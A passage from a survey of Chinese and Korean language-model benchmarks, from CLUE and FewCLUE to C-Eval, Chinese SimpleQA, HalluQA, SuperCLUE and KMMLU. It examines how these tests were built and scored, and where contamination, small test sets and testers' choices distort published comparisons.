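The idiom task is the most distinctively Chinese. One item starts with a newspaper headline about the basketball association's reform of its league, with a blank for what the association must on no account do. The options include 急功近利 (chase quick results), 画蛇添足 ("draw a snake and add feet", meaning to spoil something by overdoing it) and 本末倒置 ("take the branch for the root", meaning to get one's priorities backwards). All three are four-character idioms for a mistake, and all fit the grammar. Choosing the right answer, 本末倒置, requires knowing what each idiom means and working out from the rest of the passage which mistake the writer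 has in mind. A full item has ten options, several of them close in meaning to the right one. A fine-tuned model scores the passage with each idiom inserted in turn and picks the idiom with the highest score.

The pronoun items come from 36 works of contemporary Chinese fiction. In one item, a mobile phone next to the pillow on a bed starts to ring. The narrator finds this strange because the phone company cut off the service two months ago over an unpaid bill, and now 它 ("it") has suddenly rung. The task is to determine whether 它 refers to the phone, and the correct answer is yes. Grammatically, 它 could also refer to the bed or the pillow, so the answer depends on the fact that only the phone can ring.

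### How far behind were the models?

The best model scored about 10 points below humans on average, and more than 60% of that gap came from C³, the pronoun task and the Wikipedia questions. The model was within about 3 points of humans on the idiom, keyword and app description tasks.

The other models' pronoun scores probably mean little, even though they look respectable. Seven of the nine models scored between 61.0 and 63.5, including one with about a twentieth of BERT's parameters. When such different models score so similarly on a yes-or-no task, the most likely explanation is that they have learned little more than which answer is more common.

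The human scores are less precise than their two decimal places imply. For five of the tasks, Xu and colleagues had three people practise on 30 to 50 items and then answer 100 test items, and scored the majority answer. The other four scores come from earlier papers on those datasets. On app descriptions the three people scored 54, 80 and 50, and their majority vote scored 66. With only 100 items, a score of 66 has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the model's 63 could easily be level with it. The model beat the average individual on app descriptions and on keywords. On the pronouns, though, all three people scored at least 94, so the gap between people and the model is real on that task.

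CLUE also came with a diagnostic set written by linguists, which does not count towards the average. It has 514 sentence pairs in nine categories, such as negation, comparison and the timing of events. The pairs have the same format as OCNLI, on which the models had already been fine-tuned. The best of three models got 61.5% right, compared with 78.2% on OCNLI itself. One pair is "Xiaohong is sad" (难过) and "Xiaohong is ugly" (难看). The two adjectives share their first character, and two of the three models labelled the first sentence as implying the second. This suggests that part of their success on OCNLI came from matching overlapping characters.

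The project also gave developers a 214 GB pretraining corpus and an online leaderboard. The CLUE team built the corpus because public Chinese corpora were small (Chinese Wikipedia was only about 1.1 GB). Xu and colleagues reported that it contained 76 billion words, but at three bytes per character, 214 GB holds almost exactly that many characters, so the word count must be a good deal lower. Three of the nine models had trained on the corpus. The leaderboard scored submissions automatically and marked a result as "certified" if the model was open and the CLUE team could reproduce the score.

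### FewCLUE: learning from a handful of examples

CLUE gave models plenty of labelled examples to learn from, 50,000 of them in the case of OCNLI. Labels are expensive, and GPT-3 had just shown that a model could do a lot without them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *FewCLUE*, therefore made a version with very small training sets. (It should not be confused with CLUES, a Microsoft benchmark for few-shot learning in English.)

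FewCLUE has nine tasks. Six come from CLUE: headlines, app descriptions, sentence inference, idioms, keywords and pronouns. The new ones are judging whether a product review is positive (EPRSTMT), sorting scientific abstracts into 67 disciplines (CSLDCP) and deciding whether two remarks to a voice assistant mean the same (BUSTM). The size of the training set depends on the number of possible labels:

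- up to 3 labels: 32 examples in all
- 4 to 20 labels: 16 examples per label
- more than 20 labels: 8 examples per label

The idiom task has 42 examples, six for each of the seven positions where the right answer can appear. Each task has several training and validation splits, a public test set for research and a private one for the leaderboard. Most also have thousands of unlabelled examples. "Few-shot" here mostly means training on the few labelled examples, not putting them in the prompt.

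One method in the paper, pattern-exploiting training (PET), turns each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, to classify the review 这个手机壳很不错 ("This phone case is really nice") as positive or negative, the software adds a second sentence with a gap, 我觉得＿好 ("I think it's ＿ good"). The researcher decides in advance that 很 ("very") stands for a positive review and 不 ("not") for a negative one. The model's answer is whichever of these two words it considers more probable in the gap. During training, the program adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more probable.

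PET works because BERT and similar models were originally trained to fill in blanks. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new output layer of random numbers, so the model has to learn from the 32 reviews both what a positive review looks like and which output means "positive". With PET, the model has already learned what "very good" means from its original training.

The results below are all for a RoBERTa model. P-tuning is a variant that replaces the hand-written text around the gap with embeddings learned during training.

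| Method | Average of nine tasks | Reviews | Idioms | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 29.0 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| Zero-shot | 44.6 | 85.2 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 | 65.4 | 14.9 | 55.6 |
| PET | 57.4 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| P-tuning | 59.9 | 88.3 | 59.3 | 58.1 |
| Humans | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 98.0 |

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples was no better on average than using none (a GPT-style model tested zero-shot scored 43.4). On reviews, the fill-in-the-blank format raised scores far more than the examples did. With that format, the model scored 85.2 without any examples, and PET's 32 examples added 1.5 points. On idioms, fine-tuning barely beat guessing, while the model without any examples got more than half right, because idiom items are already fill-in-the-blank questions.

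With 32 training examples, no method scored far above chance on the pronoun task, which people find nearly trivial. Two RoBERTa models had scored 72 and 81 on this task in CLUE, where they had 1,244 training examples, so models of this kind could learn it with more data.

EFL, a method that rephrases every task as a question of whether one sentence implies another, scored 66.2 on OCNLI, while no other method in the paper scored above 44. But EFL's model had first trained on a machine-translated version of a large English dataset for the same task. That may be sensible in practice, but it means the score doesn't measure learning from 32 examples alone.

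### Why the scores moved with the training split

With training sets this small, results depend heavily on which examples a model gets. Xu and colleagues report a spread of 14 points for fine-tuning on pronouns and 9 on the voice-assistant task. A single odd review makes up 3% of a training set of 32, and if several of the positive reviews mention delivery, the model may learn to associate delivery with positive reviews.

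The validation sets cause a less obvious problem. Researchers use them to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep, but most of FewCLUE's binary tasks have validation sets of only 32 items. A model whose true accuracy is 60% will score between about 51% and 69% on such a set two times out of three, so choosing the best of several versions this way is close to random. When Xu and colleagues redrew the training and validation sets for the headline task three times, the versions that did best in validation scored 50.0, 50.8 and 51.2 on the test, compared with 53.7 for the best result.

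This is why FewCLUE supplies several splits and asks participants to train on each of them. Averaging over splits helps, but small differences remain unreliable. For instance, P-tuning's lead of 2.5 points over fine-tuning on pronouns is not meaningful given a spread of 14. The order of the methods also depends on the model. With Baidu's ERNIE 1.0 in place of RoBERTa, P-tuning fell to 54.4, behind PET at 56.4. Fill-in-the-blank methods kept their large advantage over fine-tuning when the model changed, which makes that finding more reliable.

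### ZeroCLUE and the scoring of large models

ZeroCLUE uses the FewCLUE tasks without any training examples. It suited the very large Chinese models that appeared in 2021, which were expensive to fine-tune.

*Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes models with 13 and 245 billion parameters from the server maker Inspur. The 13-billion-parameter model took first place on the ZeroCLUE leaderboard with 59.0; the previous best was 49.9. Yuan's score was about what P-tuning had achieved in FewCLUE with a much smaller model and a few dozen examples.

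A language model does not choose from a list of labels by itself, so somebody has to decide how to turn its probabilities into an answer. The obvious rule is to pick the label that the model finds most probable after the text. But some labels are simply common words, and the model favours them whatever the text says. Wu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability the label gets when the text is missing:

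score(label) = P(label | text) / P(label | no text)

They also expanded each label into five synonyms. With these two changes, the 245-billion-parameter model went from 54.3 to 86.9 on product reviews, or from near chance to near human level, without any change to its weights. Its score on scientific abstracts rose by 10 points. By comparison, size hardly mattered. With the same corrections, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 88.1 on reviews and 47.5 on abstracts, and the model 19 times its size scored 86.9 and 48.0. (The larger one had trained on less text, 180 billion tokens compared with 300 billion.)

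Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, made the same point more systematically with Baidu's 260-billion-parameter model. They tried eight scoring rules on five tasks. On idioms, the model's accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 88.6% depending on the rule, and the worst rule for idioms was the best for sentence inference. They then used a different prompt and rule for each task. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting scores also depend on the testers' choices.

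### What the comparisons prove

Many of the published scores also come from easier versions of the tasks. When Huawei's team tested its PanGu-α models with prompts, it put each possible label into a template and picked the completed text that the model rated most probable. More labels require more computation, so for headlines and app descriptions the team kept only the right label and three random wrong ones. The 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α scored 73.8 on app descriptions. Humans scored 66 in CLUE, but they had to choose from 119 categories. Sun and colleagues tested ERNIE both ways. On app descriptions, it scored 79.8 with four options and 40.4 with the full list. On headlines, it scored 72.6 with four options and 57.8 with the full list.

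Changing the format had a similar effect on the pronoun task. ERNIE scored 81.1 when the testers replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and compared the resulting sentences, but 53.5 when it had to judge whether a single given noun was right. The items in the two versions are not identical, but they are of the same kind. A reader who saw only the first score would think the problem FewCLUE had exposed was solved.

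The answers to CLUE's test sets are hidden on a server, so many teams reported scores on the development sets, whose answers are public. ERNIE's zero-shot scores are all from the development sets. If a team also uses a development set to pick its prompts and scoring rules, its score will be too high, because it is choosing whatever happens to work on those items. The score is also not quite zero-shot any more, because the labels have influenced the choice.

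The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but some of the discrepancies are large. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ERNIE on FewCLUE, it scored 86.3 on keywords in development and 76.2 on the public test set. Yuan's 13-billion-parameter model averaged 2 points higher on the ZeroCLUE server than in the team's own run, yet its pronoun score was 39.0 in one and 62.8 in the other. Neither pronoun score is good evidence of understanding, because 39.0 is below chance and 62.8 is in the narrow range where seven of CLUE's original models scored.

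Even the amount of training data varied between studies. ERNIE's nine public test scores on FewCLUE average 74.6, far above the 59.9 of the best method in the original paper, and its 85.7 on pronouns is much higher than any score there. But Sun and colleagues merged the five training splits into one, which gave the model up to five times as many examples. Most of the improvement probably comes from the model being much larger, but nobody trained the smaller model on the merged data to check.

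Zeng and colleagues' comparison of GLM-130B with ERNIE 3.0 Titan has most of these problems. GLM-130B scored higher on all seven CLUE and five FewCLUE datasets they used, with overall gains of "24.26%" on CLUE and "12.75%" on FewCLUE. These were the datasets they had finished testing, and they followed ERNIE's practice of using development sets. They found little overlap between the CLUE items and GLM-130B's training text.

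Much of the lead comes from two reading-comprehension datasets, CMRC 2018 and DRCD, on which GLM-130B did at least 260% better than ERNIE. ERNIE answered only 17% and 21% of the questions exactly right. Even on a cautious reading of "260%", the gains on these two datasets raised the seven-task average by more than 8 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the format suited their model, which was trained to fill in gaps in text.

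The two models were also not zero-shot in the same sense, because GLM-130B's pretraining had included instruction datasets. None of these were Chinese test tasks, and Zeng and colleagues argue that every Chinese dataset therefore counts as a zero-shot test, because the model has to transfer what it learned from one language to another. That definition is defensible, but a model trained to answer questions in English has an advantage over one that was not, and the comparison treats that advantage as skill in Chinese.

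A lead on all twelve datasets is still hard to explain by prompts and luck alone, so GLM-130B was probably the better model for these tasks when used without training. The size of the lead is much less certain. To measure it, somebody would have to run both models on the private test sets, with the same label lists and the same effort on prompts.

### CUGE, a rival suite

In *CUGE*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2021), a group led by Tsinghua University, criticised existing suites, including CLUE, for collecting whatever datasets were popular and averaging scores that are not on the same scale. They first chose seven abilities to test, partly from the syllabus of China's college entrance exam, and then selected 18 tasks and 21 datasets to cover them. Besides classification and reading tasks like CLUE's, their suite requires a model to translate, summarise, hold a conversation, solve maths problems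 and match classical poems to modern descriptions of them. The two suites share only one dataset, C³.

CUGE's scoring scheme divides a model's score on each dataset by that of a small reference model, mT5-Small, and multiplies the result by 100. It averages these ratios by task, then by ability, then overall. Dividing by the reference score lets BLEU, which is low even for decent translations, count as much as accuracy.

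Ratios also have a drawback because they give more weight to gains on tasks where the reference model is weak. On maths problems, CPM-2, the best model at launch, scored 69.4 and the reference model, mT5-Small, scored 18.4, for a ratio of 377%. On poem matching, mT5-Small scored 87.7, so even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 114%.

The published overall scores do not seem to follow this procedure. For the three models tested against mT5-Small, Yao and colleagues give totals of 117, 152 and 157. Averaging the seven ratios, as they describe, gives about 124, 183 and 194. The published totals instead match each model's average raw score divided by the reference model's, so they still reflect the unequal scales that CUGE was meant to remove. The models rank in the same order either way, but CPM-2's advantage over the reference model is 57% in the published totals and 94% when the ratios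 are averaged.

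## Which Chinese benchmarks followed CLUE?

CLUE and FewCLUE test whether a model can choose the right label from a fixed list, usually after training on examples of the task. People who use chat models type questions in ordinary words and read the replies, so a score for sorting headlines into 15 topics is of little use to them. From 2023, test makers turned to exam questions, short factual questions and open questions that a person or another model grades.

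The change also revealed large differences between models. GLM-130B had beaten ERNIE 3.0 Titan on every CLUE dataset its developers tried, but it scored 44.0 on C-Eval's exam questions, behind ChatGPT with 51.0 and GPT-4 with 66.4.

### Exam questions: C-Eval and CMMLU

C-Eval, introduced in Huang, Bai and colleagues' *C-EVAL* (2023), has 13,948 four-option multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, at middle school, high school, university and professional level. About a third are in science, technology, engineering and maths. The rest range from Chinese literature to the qualifying exams for tour guides, tax accountants and civil servants.

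Huang and colleagues argue that even a flawless translation of an English test would be inadequate, because a model for Chinese users should know Chinese law, history and culture. C-Eval has no category for China-specific subjects, although some of its subjects, such as Mao Zedong Thought and the legal qualification exam, would belong in one.

Exam benchmarks are at risk of contamination, meaning that test items or answers end up in a model's training data. Questions from China's national exams are widely available online, so Huang and colleagues used mock exams and small local ones instead. Most came from PDF and Word files, which are less likely to reach a training corpus as clean text. Around 2,000 questions came, with permission, from a website that does not offer them free. They also kept the answers to 12,342 questions private, so developers upload their model's answers to a website,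 which returns a score.

*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 67 subjects. The total is 11,528 questions in the text but 11,582 in a table, and the table's rows add up to 11,582. The table lists 15 subjects as specific to China (16 in the text), with 2,572 questions, or 22% of the total. In these subjects, such as driving rules, food culture and traditional Chinese medicine, the right answer may be different elsewhere, or the subject may not exist there.

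Four paid annotators spent about 250 hours collecting the questions. They looked for mock exams, quiz shows and material that was hard to find online, and took more than 80% of the questions from PDFs. Li and colleagues checked a 5% sample and estimate that about 2% of the questions have a wrong or missing answer. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they published all the answers, which makes CMMLU easier to run but easier to train on, deliberately or by accident. The two tests share only 74 questions.

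The 2026 scores below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's fourth generation of models. They are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet tuned for chat.

| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT, at launch of the tests | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4, at launch of the tests | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 base | 90.4 | 88.9 |
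| DeepSeek-V4-Flash base | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro base | 93.1 | 90.8 |

All of these scores use five examples in the prompt, except the two C-Eval scores at launch, which are zero-shot. This difference in prompting cannot explain much of a 27-point rise.

Both tests are now close to saturated. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash, yet it leads by only 1.0 point on C-Eval and 0.4 on CMMLU, and DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 as a tie. The two models scored 55.2 and 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, an English test of short factual questions, so they differ a lot in factual recall. If 2% of CMMLU's questions are faulty, scores on it also can't rise much further.

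It is hard to say how much of the rise since 2023 is due to contamination. If leaked answers were the main cause, CMMLU, whose answers are all public, would probably have the higher scores, but it has the lower ones. This is weak evidence, since the questions also differ in difficulty.

### Short factual questions: Chinese SimpleQA

Multiple-choice exams don't show what a model does when it lacks the answer, because it can always pick a letter. OpenAI addressed this in English with SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single, checkable answer. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a test of the same kind with 3,000 questions, made by a team at Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's shopping division.

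A language model wrote 10,000 question-answer pairs based on passages that He and colleagues supplied from Wikipedia and similar sources. The team then discarded every question that GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus all answered correctly, which left about 6,310. Automatic checks against a set of rules and against Google and Bing results removed another 2,840.

In the last step, two human annotators independently searched for the answer to each question and gave at least two web sources, and a third settled disagreements. The team kept a question only if the human answer matched the model's.

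One rule is that a question must have exactly one answer. He and colleagues give the example of asking which year Zhu Qizhen ascended the throne. That question breaks the rule because Zhu, a Ming emperor, lost his throne and later regained it, so 1435 and 1457 are both right.

A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted, this simplifies to

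F = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at launch, answered 63.8% correctly and attempted 87.8%, so its F was 2 × 0.638 / 1.878, or 67.9%.

The formula gives only a little credit for abstaining. Another guess raises F if its chance of being right is more than half the current F, so a model with an F of 60 should guess whenever an answer has more than a 30% chance of being right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 27.4% of the questions and was right on 63.6% of those it attempted. GPT-4o declined 1.4% and was right on 60.1% of those it attempted, but got the higher F, 59.7 to 53.5. Someone who minds false answers more than missing ones might well prefer Claude's behaviour.

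The results by topic show why a Chinese version was worth making. In natural science, o1-preview scored 72.3 and Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 70.4. On the 323 questions about Chinese culture, Doubao-pro scored 61.8 and GLM-4-Plus 56.5, while o1-preview scored 45.7 and GPT-4o 39.4. The gaps on Chinese culture are too large to be chance. Doubao-pro ranked twelfth on the English SimpleQA and second on the Chinese one.

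### Trick questions: HalluQA

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, a more adversarial benchmark. Of its 450 questions, 206 test knowledge and 244 are designed to mislead the model.

One of the trap questions is 我在爷爷的100岁寿宴上可不可以祝他长命百岁？ ("At my grandfather's 100th birthday banquet, may I wish him 长命百岁?"). The phrase is a standard good wish that a dictionary might translate as "long life", and a model that relies on that meaning will answer that the wish is fine and kind. Cheng and colleagues list this as the wrong answer. The four characters literally mean "long life, a hundred years", so saying them to a man who is already a hundred implies that his time is up. To answer correctly, a model has to account for the number in a phrase that people normally use without thinking about it. Translating the phrase as "long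 life" would remove the problem from the question.

Cheng and colleagues selected most of the questions for difficulty. They kept a knowledge question only if ChatGPT and an in-house Chinese model each got it wrong at least three times out of five. For most of the trap questions, they required GLM-130B to fail three times out of five. At launch, 18 of the 24 models they tested gave acceptable answers to fewer than half the questions. A score on these questions does not estimate how often a model makes things up in ordinary use, and it is unfair to the models used to filter the questions.

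GPT-4 grades each HalluQA answer against examples of right answers, and it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time. Unlike in Chinese SimpleQA, an answer of "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless the question really is unanswerable. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure what each model knows, and a refusal hides that. But "hallucination" normally means a false statement, and a model that admits ignorance has not made one. Two models with the same HalluQA score may therefore differ a great deal in how often they mislead people.

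### Open questions: SuperCLUE

The group behind CLUE had its own answer to chat models. With colleagues at Westlake University, it built a benchmark that combines three kinds of evidence, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, describe:

- **User votes.** Visitors to a website typed a question, read answers from two anonymous models and chose the better one. The team collected 9,900 votes.
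- **Open questions.** The set has 300 questions and 300 follow-ups, spread over ten abilities such as role-play, calculation, coding and safety. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from ChatGPT, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it won or tied.
- **Multiple-choice questions.** GPT-3.5 turned the same 300 opening questions into four-option items, and people corrected them.

The multiple-choice and open questions have the same content, so comparing the scores isolates the effect of the format. Seven of the eight Chinese models looked nearly equal on multiple choice, scoring between 55.7 and 60.7, but they ranged from 22.0 to 57.9 on the open questions.

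The open scores, however, depend on the judgement of GPT-4, which was also one of the models tested and scored 94.6. Xu and colleagues report that it agreed well with human raters, but one of their own examples raises some doubt. A riddle asks how you can throw a ball as hard as you can and have it come back without it touching anything or anyone returning it. The usual answer is to throw it straight up. One model mentioned gravity, and the other gave tips on putting spin on the ball and choosing the right kind. GPT-4 preferred the tips, calling them more comprehensive.

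User votes ranked the models differently again. RWKV-World, a small open model, scored 19.7 on multiple choice, which is worse than guessing, and 12.5 on the open questions. Yet users rated its answers at least as good as the other model's in 80% of its match-ups, a higher share than for two Chinese models that had beaten it on both other measures. Perhaps users asked easier questions or liked its style. A single SuperCLUE ranking would depend heavily on how the organisers weighted the three parts.

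### What developers report in 2026

Several Chinese developers still run these tests, mostly on base models. *GLM-5* (2026), about a Zhipu model, gives base-model scores for C-Eval (88.8), Chinese SimpleQA (74.6), and CLUE's pronoun task and C³ reading questions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes tests on C-Eval, CMMLU and Chinese SimpleQA. *DeepSeek-V4* describes testing base models on C-Eval, CMMLU, the CLUE pronoun task and a Chinese maths test.

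Scores on the two CLUE tasks have stopped tracking progress, although they never reached the human level. On pronouns, the base models of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 scored 85.2 and 84.2, compared with 81.4 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa in 2020 and 98.0 for humans. On C³, GLM-5 scored 80.3, less than its predecessor's 83.1. The gain of about four points on pronouns does not measure six years of progress, because RoBERTa had trained on more than a thousand examples of the task, whereas DeepSeek's base model was given five in its prompt.

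Tests of finished models include very little Chinese. DeepSeek's main comparison of V4-Pro with its rivals has 22 tests, and only Chinese SimpleQA is specifically in Chinese. The leaderboard in *OpenCompass* (2026), a Chinese evaluation platform, averages six general tests of instruction-following, science, maths, coding and broad knowledge, and none was designed to test Chinese.

DeepSeek's comparison does provide Chinese scores for American models. The table below shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

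| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.9 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.0 | 38.1 |

An American model came first on the Chinese test, and two of the three Chinese models came last. The Chinese models did have some advantage in their own language. Kimi was 8 points behind GPT-5.4 on the English test but only 1 point behind on the Chinese one. The two tests have different questions, so the two columns do not show that any model knows more in Chinese than in English.

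The scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to reason. V4-Pro scored 75.8 on Chinese SimpleQA when it answered immediately and 84.4 at maximum effort, a difference as large as its lead over Kimi. These scores count only correct answers, so models no longer get credit for abstaining.

DeepSeek uses its own private tests to measure how well its models do practical work in Chinese. It reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7% of comparisons on everyday writing and lost 34.1%. On the hardest writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro, 52.0% to 45.9%. DeepSeek also had annotators do a blind comparison of V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in fields such as law and finance. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time.

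Because the tasks are private, no developer can have trained on them by accident, but outsiders cannot check whether they are typical. DeepSeek chose the tasks and sells one of the products compared, although publishing a result that favours Claude adds some credibility. With only 30 tasks, the 63% figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, even with every tie counted in DeepSeek's favour.

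### Newer tests in Chinese

Some of the newest native benchmarks cover language that changes too fast for exams. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests 18 models on newly coined Chinese words. In some tasks, the model must restore the original form behind a coinage, and only an exact match counts. In another, it writes a definition, which a large Qwen model marks as right or wrong. Four of the 18 models are also Qwen models, so repeating the grading with an unrelated judge would be worthwhile.

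*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) covers an internet slang in which writers replace parts of an ordinary Chinese sentence. One task is to translate the slang back into standard Chinese. The usual automatic measures, such as BLEU, work badly for this task because most of the sentence stays the same, so a model that copied the slang unchanged would get a high score without understanding it.

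*See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025) extends the idea of Chinese SimpleQA to pictures, with short factual questions about images in 56 subtopics.

Other benchmarks test agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. BrowseComp-ZH is a 2025 Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's web-browsing test BrowseComp. *LongSeeker* (2026), a paper on search agents, cites both. DeepSeek's comparison of finished models includes BrowseComp but not BrowseComp-ZH.

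*WildClawBench* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, has 60 long, human-written tasks in two languages, including Chinese. The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 62.2%. The overall score combines the two languages, and changing the software through which a model uses its tools shifted one model's score by up to 18 points. A difference between an agent's skill in Chinese and in the other language would therefore have to be large to show up in the overall score.

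## Which benchmarks test models in Korean?

When Naver tested HyperCLOVA in 2021, Korean had no few-shot suite like FewCLUE, so the team selected its own tests: film reviews, the reading-comprehension dataset KorQuAD, Korean-English sentence pairs for translation, and two tasks from KLUE, a suite released earlier that year. Korean benchmarks have since shifted, much as Chinese ones have, from classification tasks to exams and short factual questions.

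### KLUE and KoBEST

KLUE (Korean Language Understanding Evaluation) has eight tasks, all written in Korean rather than translated:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Topic classification | Sort a news headline into one of seven topics |
| Sentence similarity | Rate how close two sentences are in meaning |
| Sentence inference | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither |
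| Named entities | Mark the people, places, dates and so on in a sentence |
| Relation extraction | Say how two marked names are related, such as a person and an employer |
| Dependency parsing | Find which word each word in a sentence depends on |
| Reading comprehension | Find the answer to a question in a passage |
| Dialogue tracking | Keep track of what a customer wants during a conversation |

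KLUE includes picking out names, which CLUE left out, and parsing, which Korean grammar makes rather different from parsing in English. Like CLUE, KLUE was designed for models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples.

KoBEST followed in 2022 with five tasks that are easier to use as prompts. The model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, chooses the best continuation of a story, and judges whether a review containing a negation is positive. In the fifth task, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The word 배 (*bae*), for example, can mean a pear, a boat or a stomach.

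### Tests of Korean knowledge

A model can do well on most of KLUE and KoBEST while knowing little about Korea. HAE-RAE Bench, from 2023, was an early attempt to test that knowledge. It has 1,538 questions in six categories, including loanwords, rare words, history and general knowledge. CLIcK followed in 2024 with 1,995 multiple-choice questions. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they come from official exams and teaching materials. Some questions cover Korean society, history and law, and others cover grammar and usage.

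Both tests are small, and neither covers professional or technical subjects. Developers who wanted a broad exam in Korean often used a translation of MMLU, an English-language exam benchmark that includes questions on American law.

### KMMLU

Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, entirely from Korean exams. They collected 371,002 questions from 533 sources, including licensing exams, the civil-service aptitude test and the university entrance exam, and kept 243,777 after removing duplicates and badly formatted items. The test set has 35,030 four-option questions in 45 subjects, from Korean history to gas engineering, and most of the remaining questions form a training set.

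When the KMMLU benchmark was launched, the best model that anyone could download scored 50.5%. The later conference version of *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the top downloadable model as Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which scored 50.8% and had been trained mainly on English and Chinese. HyperCLOVA X scored 53.4%, and GPT-4 had the highest score at 59.95%.

Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of knowledge. Qwen-7B scored 18.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models could write anything in reply but got no credit if they didn't give an answer letter, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

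The human average of 62.6% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 59.95%. It comes from real test-takers' results on about 90% of the exams in the collection, and some groups of test-takers were far more expert than others. Son and colleagues also filled the test set with the questions that people got wrong most often, so if the 62.6% covers the whole collection, people would score lower on the test set.

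Two of the paper's authors checked ten KMMLU questions from each subject, 450 in all, and judged that 20.4% required knowledge of Korean customs, institutions or law, compared with none of 570 questions from a machine-translated MMLU. They judged the phrasing natural in 98.4% of the KMMLU questions and 86.1% of the translated ones. One KMMLU question asks how far the outer wall of an apartment block must be from a road. Others use 우리나라 ("our country"), which the reader must infer means Korea.

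The other four fifths of the questions mostly test knowledge that is not specific to any country, which suits models trained mainly on English. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 40.3%, although only 0.06% of its training text was Korean.

Son and colleagues picked out 1,305 questions that require knowledge specific to Korea. GPT-4 scored 51.2% on these, 8.7 points below its overall score, and HyperCLOVA X scored 50.0%, 3.4 points below its own. In Korean history, HyperCLOVA X led by 44% to 35%. HyperCLOVA X, which was built for Korean, therefore had an advantage on Korean topics, but it only roughly offset GPT-4's general lead.

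Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On a harder subset of 4,104 questions, it raised HyperCLOVA X's score from 17.1% to 27.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 30.5% to 25.3%. GPT-4 Turbo improved in science and engineering but fell from 33.4% to 19.7% in the humanities and social sciences.

### Errors in KMMLU and the repaired versions

Son and colleagues had released the questions for public comment for six months and corrected 741 of them. A good many faults remained. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, found problems in 7.66% of the test set:

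- 1,284 questions had unclear wording or bad grammar, such as stray spaces between syllables.
- 846 had faulty notation, such as "m2" for m².
- 512 lacked something needed to answer them, such as a table or an image.
- 42 gave away the answer in the question.

They found the leaked answers by matching text and used GPT-4o to identify the other errors, so the counts are approximate. They also found that 5.36% of the test questions were duplicates of one another and that 5.46% overlapped with the training set. Another 1.88% appeared in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text that developers use for pretraining.

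The leaked answers barely affect the total score. Even if a model got all 42 right because of the leak, its score would rise by only about 0.1 points. The overlap with the training set could distort scores more, because a developer who trains a model on the official training questions also trains it on some of the test questions.

Hong and colleagues made two replacements for KMMLU. One, KMMLU-Redux, has 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams, which are open only to people with a degree or nine years of experience. The team kept the latest edition of each exam, removed faulty and duplicate questions, and discarded those that at least four of seven small models could answer. Models score lower on KMMLU-Redux than on KMMLU, but they rank almost identically on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.995, so KMMLU's faults had little effect on the rankings.

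KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 professional licences, including those for lawyers, tax accountants, pharmacists and doctors of Korean medicine. Most of the questions come directly from official PDF files, and 23 people checked the extracted text. The team promised to replace the questions every year with ones from the latest exams, before they could leak into training data. The set still had 2,822 questions when Kim and colleagues downloaded it in June 2026, so the first replacement may be overdue.

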